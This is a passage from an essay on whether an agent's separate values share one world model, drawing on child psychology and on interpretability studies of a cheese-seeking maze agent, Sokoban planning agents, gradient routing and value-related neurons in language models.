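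The experiments also make sharing easy, because coloured shapes don't conflict with anything or upset anyone, and people learn about them in similar surroundings. A belief that a child formed when she was frightened could be much harder to combine with one she formed years later when she was calm. Shohamy and Daw also leave open whether people use memories of individual occasions or a general map built from many of them.

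### What the information is for

In a 1982 paper, David Lewis described a mistake of his own that illustrates the middle position. He had believed that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis said that his beliefs were split into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put them together, he decided that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

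Lewis's fragmented beliefs resemble the contradictory beliefs in Ecker's therapy, except that Lewis corrected his as soon as he considered them together. His beliefs about Nassau Street involved no fear, so we can't infer from them how easily an emotional belief would change.

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea by asking what a person can use a piece of information for. Most people find it hard to name an English word that ends in "mt", but they can immediately say whether "dreamt" is one. They can use the information to check a word but not to find one. Elga and Rayo therefore describe what someone knows with an *access table*, which lists the information available for each purpose.

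If *K*(*p*) is the information available for purpose *p*, we can state the three positions like this:

- With one shared model, *K*(*p*) is the same for every purpose.
- With sealed models, *K*(*p*) contains only what the person learned in connection with *p*.
- With overlapping models, *K*(*p*) differs from one purpose to another, but the contents overlap, and a reminder can make more information available.

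If the middle position is right, part of the child's access table might look like this:

| What she needs the information for | "Juice is sweet" | "Adults expect thanks for presents" |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to drink the juice | Available | Available after a reminder |
| Deciding what to say to her grandmother | Available if she is thinking of the taste | Available |
| Answering "What does juice taste like?" | Available | Probably not available |

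An access table shows what a person can do with what she knows, but not how her brain stores it. The same table could come from one store searched with different cues or from several stores with limited access to one another. Correcting her information might help distinguish these cases. If there is one record of where the juice is, changing it should change every use of it. If there are two, one can be out of date while the other is correct, and the thirsty child may keep going to the kitchen after telling someone that the juice is in the garage. But a failure to recall the correction would look the same unless you reminded her of it first.

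#### When people keep two accounts

Shtulman (2026), in *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?*, asks why experience sometimes produces two representations of the same thing. For example, we see the sun cross the sky every day but learn at school that the earth goes round the sun. Shtulman thinks most people keep both accounts, and that the same happens with heat, gravity, illness and much else.

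His evidence comes from cases where the two conflict. When people have to judge statements as quickly as possible, they are slower and less accurate with "the earth orbits the sun" than with "the moon orbits the earth". The second statement is true on either account, but the first is false if you go by what you see.

The delay is good evidence that the old account survives, but it also shows that the two accounts aren't isolated from each other. If only the scientific account were active when people read the statement, nothing would slow them down, which suggests that both accounts affect the same answer.

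Shtulman suggests that people separate details by when or where they learned them, or by how they interpreted them at the time, but he considers the exact conditions an open question. The child could then have separate representations of juice and manners if she learned about one when she was thirsty and the other when visitors came. But adults often teach manners while handing over juice, which would join the two representations. Shtulman's usual test wouldn't help here because it relies on contradictions, and juice being sweet doesn't contradict adults wanting thanks.

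### Can the child's manners make use of the sweetness?

Shards usually don't need to use all the information in a shared world model. For example, the rule "say thank you when someone gives you something" applies to juice, medicine and socks, so a child who follows it will ignore whether the gift is sweet, even if that information is available.

To find out whether she could use it, you would need a rule of manners that depends on taste. Suppose the child's parents teach her to say "thank you, how delicious" for sweet things and just "thank you" for everything else. They use cakes and biscuits in the lessons, but never drinks. Then her grandmother hands her a pouch of juice, which she has drunk many times before.

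With one shared model, she should say "how delicious" the first time, before she has taken a sip. With sealed models, she would need separate lessons for juice, even if someone had just asked her what juice tastes like. If the models overlap, that question could prompt her to say it without those lessons, and so could thirst. The experiment is structured much like the one with the squares and circles, since she has learned that juice is sweet and that sweet things call for certain words, but nobody has taught her to say those words about juice. You would also have to check that she can apply the new rule to a familiar cake she hasn't practised with, since she might fail with the juice only because she hasn't understood the rule.

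Adults can surely do this, since a dinner guest can praise a dish that nobody taught him to praise. The experiments with shapes and unfamiliar foods suggest that a child who understood the rule could often do the same, though most of the evidence on people comes from adults. If she did, she would be using the fact that juice is sweet to choose her words as well as her drink, and her politeness would not depend on a sealed model. She might still forget to be polite when she was too thirsty to think about anything but drinking.

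## Values and world models inside trained networks

Artificial networks are easier to study than a child's mind, where nobody can check whether knowledge of juice and knowledge of manners belong to one model or two. An experimenter can read every number inside a network, change a few of them and run it again. In 2023 Turner supervised a study that did this with the cheese-seeking maze agent that Pope discussed on AXRP.

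### The agent that looked for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied the agent's network, which other researchers had trained. It had 3.5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its input was a small picture of the maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area of squares at the top right, but in the study it could be anywhere.

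In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict what it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the corner. The straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even when they controlled for the number of steps to it. An agent that weighed only the length of the walk would ignore the straight-line distance. Nearby cheese therefore seems to activate the agent's tendency to seek it, which is the kind of dependence on context that shard theory predicts.

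About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each of which is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers appeared where the cheese was. To test whether these 11 channels affected the agent's choices, Mini and colleagues replaced their numbers with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

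Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. Mini and colleagues scored such changes by the average probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes, the score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must have been tracking the cheese too. Mini and colleagues describe the agent's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". If we counted shards by their location in the network, this one tendency to seek cheese could be a dozen shards or more.

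It is less clear that the channels contain a *preference* for cheese. Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted that difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved as if it hadn't seen any. The subtraction may therefore have removed information about the cheese rather than a desire for it. The eleven channels likewise seem to hold the cheese's location, which later parts of the network turn into movement.

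Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals that depend on context, and that this may be a good description of such networks in general. Some readers thought the result followed from how this kind of training works, with or without shard theory. One reader offered to bet at even odds that an agent trained with an explicit world model would get the cheese more than 90% of the time. A defender of the shard view said such an outcome would be somewhat surprising.

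The study leaves the question about world models open. The channels represent where the cheese is now, not what will happen if the agent turns left. Even as a model of the present, they may be trivial by the standard of Li and colleagues, since the cheese is visible in the picture and a simple calculation might find it. The agent needs information about the walls whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. If it used the same representation of the walls for both, its two tendencies would share a model, but the experiments didn't test this.

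### Plans that nobody built in

Sokoban is a better place to look for predictions. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played Sokoban well despite *model-free* training, meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the world.

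Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent kept track of two things for each square of the board: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Simple linear calculations on the 32 numbers that the network holds for each square recovered both directions far better than the same calculations on the board itself. Together, the recovered directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

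To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They then changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. When they changed the agent's own planned path, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. When they changed the planned path of a box, the success rate was 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time.

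The agent therefore has internal plans that guide its actions. But the state that represents "a box will move left from here" is accurate only because the agent is going to push the box left, so it is both a forecast and an intention, much like the representations Millikan described.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to separating the two. They analyzed another network of the same design and found that 59 of its 96 channels held planned routes. Wiping what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference is due to the larger number of route channels, but wiping a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

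The connections between these channels build the routes. If a route has a box moving right from one square, the connections add activity to the next square on the right, where the box would end up. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a transition model, the kind of knowledge we wrote as *T*. Targets add positive activity, while obstacles add negative activity that spreads back along a route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

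Roughly, the connections make predictions, while the activity represents how good it is to push a box in a certain direction from a certain square. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare the activity to the value *Q*.

The separation isn't complete, though. Each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route earns less, but the activity along a route doesn't fall with its length. The agent prefers short routes because the connections extend all routes at a limited speed, and the shorter one usually joins up first. The connections that predict where a push leads therefore also produce the preference for short routes, and an experimenter has no separate weight on length to change.

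The network uses the same connections for every box, which suggests one shared model, but this type of network more or less guarantees that result because it applies the same connections at every square of the board. The agent also has only one aim, so we can't tell from it whether two shards with different aims would share a world model.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) looks for predictions in the cached values of model-free agents. Cached values for several goals can together record what an action leads to, although a single value doesn't. Suppose the child kept a value for licking the juice for each taste she might want, and getting the taste she wanted was worth 1. If the values were 0.9 for sweetness and 0.1 for sourness, they would also be the probabilities of the two tastes. The same principle applies to more distant goals, but the calculation is harder. In one test, an agent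 controlling a simulated robot arm had practised only four goals, and versions of the agent that performed better also tended to contain a more accurate model.

As with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the model belongs to the collection of values and not to any one of them.

### When training would separate the parts

An agent trained in the ordinary way has no obvious reason to keep its knowledge in separate compartments. *Selection processes for subagents*, a forum post presented as rough ideas, nevertheless suggests several pressures that could split a network into parts with different aims. An animal that meets a predator may not have time to find out how fast the predator is before planning a response, so it would benefit from preparing to fight and to flee in parallel. Training may also find several small circuits more easily than one big circuit that does everything. And if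 the need for food stays the same while the danger from predators comes and goes, learning a separate system for each may be easier than repeatedly revising a single one.

These are mostly reasons to separate *aims*. According to the post, parts with different aims could probably still share a "backend" world model, particularly if a second copy would take a lot of resources. This is close to Pope and Turner's picture, though it is a guess rather than a result.

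A reply to the post proposed a way to vary how separable a task is. A network has to find the median of all the numbers in two groups of equal size. If every number in one group is smaller than every number in the other, one part of the network can find the largest of the small numbers, another can find the smallest of the large ones, and the answer is halfway between. The more the groups overlap, the more numbers the two parts have to compare with each other. By Ruthenis's argument about pooling, the child's knowledge of juice and of manners would be like two groups with little overlap.

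#### Forcing a separation

You can also impose a separation during training. Networks learn by *backpropagation*, which works out how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Turner and colleagues blocked some of these adjustments so that certain examples changed only a chosen region of the network.

In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They directed what it learned from the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers, and what it learned from 5 to 9 to the other half. A second network, given only the half for 5 to 9, could redraw those digits but produced almost the same blur for every picture of a digit from 0 to 4. However, a network trained in the normal way on only one set of digits could redraw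 the other set quite well, so it took some effort to keep knowledge of the two sets apart.

In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with two modules that resemble a pair of shards. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid, where it could reach a diamond or a ghost. Whenever the experimenters could see which one it had reached, they updated only the matching module. They could then steer the agent to diamonds by using only the diamond module. This worked to some extent even when they could see the outcome for only 1% of the squares. Each module received the whole state of the grid and learned its own way of getting around it, so if the modules contain any world models, those models are largely separate. But the experimenters created this separation by building two modules and controlling what each one learned.

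Even when researchers force a network to separate its functions, the separation can be incomplete. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small region and then deleted it. The model's error rose by 1.69 on virology but also by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the model evidently used the region for other text too. After brief retraining, including on two virology texts, the increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for educational text, so the lasting effect was mainly on virology.

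Later research has had mixed results. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) blocks changes to the connections themselves instead of blocking the error signal as it passes through the network, so less of the unwanted knowledge leaks into the rest. It also trains the model to work without the region that will later be removed. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which tried to confine memorised text to certain neurons, found that blocking adjustments made the model worse even before those neurons were removed. The longer training went on, the more removing them damaged the model's general performance. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable modules of a model that already has many, while leaving the parts that all the modules share unchanged. Even in this model, most of the network is still shared.

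### Looking for values in language models

Several groups have looked for values in language models that had not been divided into parts in advance, but they don't all mean the same thing by "value".

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) treat value as the chance that the model will end up with a correct answer. They could predict this from fewer than 1% of the units in a layer, before the model began to answer. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single early layer lowered one model's score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while removing as many random units made almost no difference. They also tested the effect on recalling facts in one such layer, and it was small.

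These units predict success, which is different from wanting it. Xu and colleagues also call their evidence preliminary, partly because some of the units they removed may carry unusually large signals, so removing them could disrupt the model's reasoning whether or not they predict success.

Other papers use "value" in its everyday sense. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) links fewer than 0.4% of neurons to the broad human values in a well-known psychological theory. Altering more of these neurons changed the models' value scores more. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) uses a similar approach for Chinese social values and tests the neurons it finds by switching them off. Neither result shows that each value has its own separate part of the network. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) examines a model's usual values and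 the values a prompt tells it to express, and has to distinguish components shared by both from components specific to one.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) has the most useful design for telling preference from description. It had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, then looked for a pattern of activity that predicted which tasks each model preferred. Because such a pattern might only reflect what a task is about, the study also tested whether the response to the same task changed when the model's evaluation of it changed, for example when the model took on an evil persona. This test is much like making rats short of sodium and showing them the salt lever again. The study also tested whether adding the pattern changed the model's choices.

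But finding a preference this way doesn't show where the knowledge behind it is stored. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that identifying neurons that matter for a task doesn't show that they form a causally independent module.

#### Splitting up the connections

Instead of choosing a value and searching for its neurons, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to divide a whole network into its working parts. They wrote each table of connection strengths, *W*, as a sum of very simple tables:

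*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the incoming activity, *v*, and produces one pattern in the output, *u*. The terms were then adjusted so that as few as possible were necessary for any given input, and so that any combination of the unnecessary ones could be removed without much effect. This last condition is strict enough that two terms that cancel each other out both count as necessary, because they can only be removed together.

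The method builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives two reasons for this approach. Methods that look at activity can split what seems to be one feature into several, and if training writes mechanisms into the connections, it makes sense to look for them there.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a small language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text. Many had a recognisable function, and the researchers could change how the model predicted emotions by editing some of them by hand.

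The division into parts is still rough. With only the necessary parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. The division held up under a short search for harmful combinations of removals, but not under a longer one.

These parts resemble shards in being small, physically identifiable and active only in certain contexts. But the model had learned only to predict text and had never been shaped by reward, so by Pope and Turner's definition it has no shards. Training on prediction alone can evidently produce parts that depend on context, so finding such parts in a network is weak evidence that they carry values.

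They aren't much like Sotala's miniature world models either. Each part contributes to a prediction, but the model needs a couple of hundred of them at once to predict a single word.

### From networks to a child's memory

The cheese agent shows that a single tendency can be spread over many places in a network, and the Sokoban agent shows that reward alone can produce something that predicts the results of actions. These results refute any claim that either is impossible in a system that learns from reward, but we can't infer from them what happens in a child.

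A closer comparison is easier to justify if Pope and Turner are right that the cortex starts out more or less random and learns from prediction and reward. There are still large differences. Backpropagation adjusts each connection according to its effect on the error, whereas the inborn credit assignment that Udell imagined strengthens whatever happened to be active. The cheese agent has no hunger to make cheese more attractive on one day than another. It also can't remember a particular maze, so it has nothing like the child's memory of a particular sip of juice.

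Language models have something a little closer to a memory network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes evidence that certain layers store facts in a lookup-like form, where a pattern in the input retrieves an associated output. But it also describes the search for such places as looking for where knowledge is easiest to read or has the most influence, and the same knowledge may be stored elsewhere too.

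A more direct test of Sotala's claim would give an artificial agent two aims, such as finding cheese and finding water, and then change a fact that matters to both. Suppose a door in the maze now opens only from the left, and the agent learns this while only cheese earns a reward. If it takes the door into account the next time it looks for water, its two aims share at least that piece of knowledge. If it keeps walking into the door until it relearns this while looking for water, that would be good evidence for separate models. Researchers could also use gradient routing to train a second agent with deliberately separated modules, to check that the test can detect knowledge that isn't shared.
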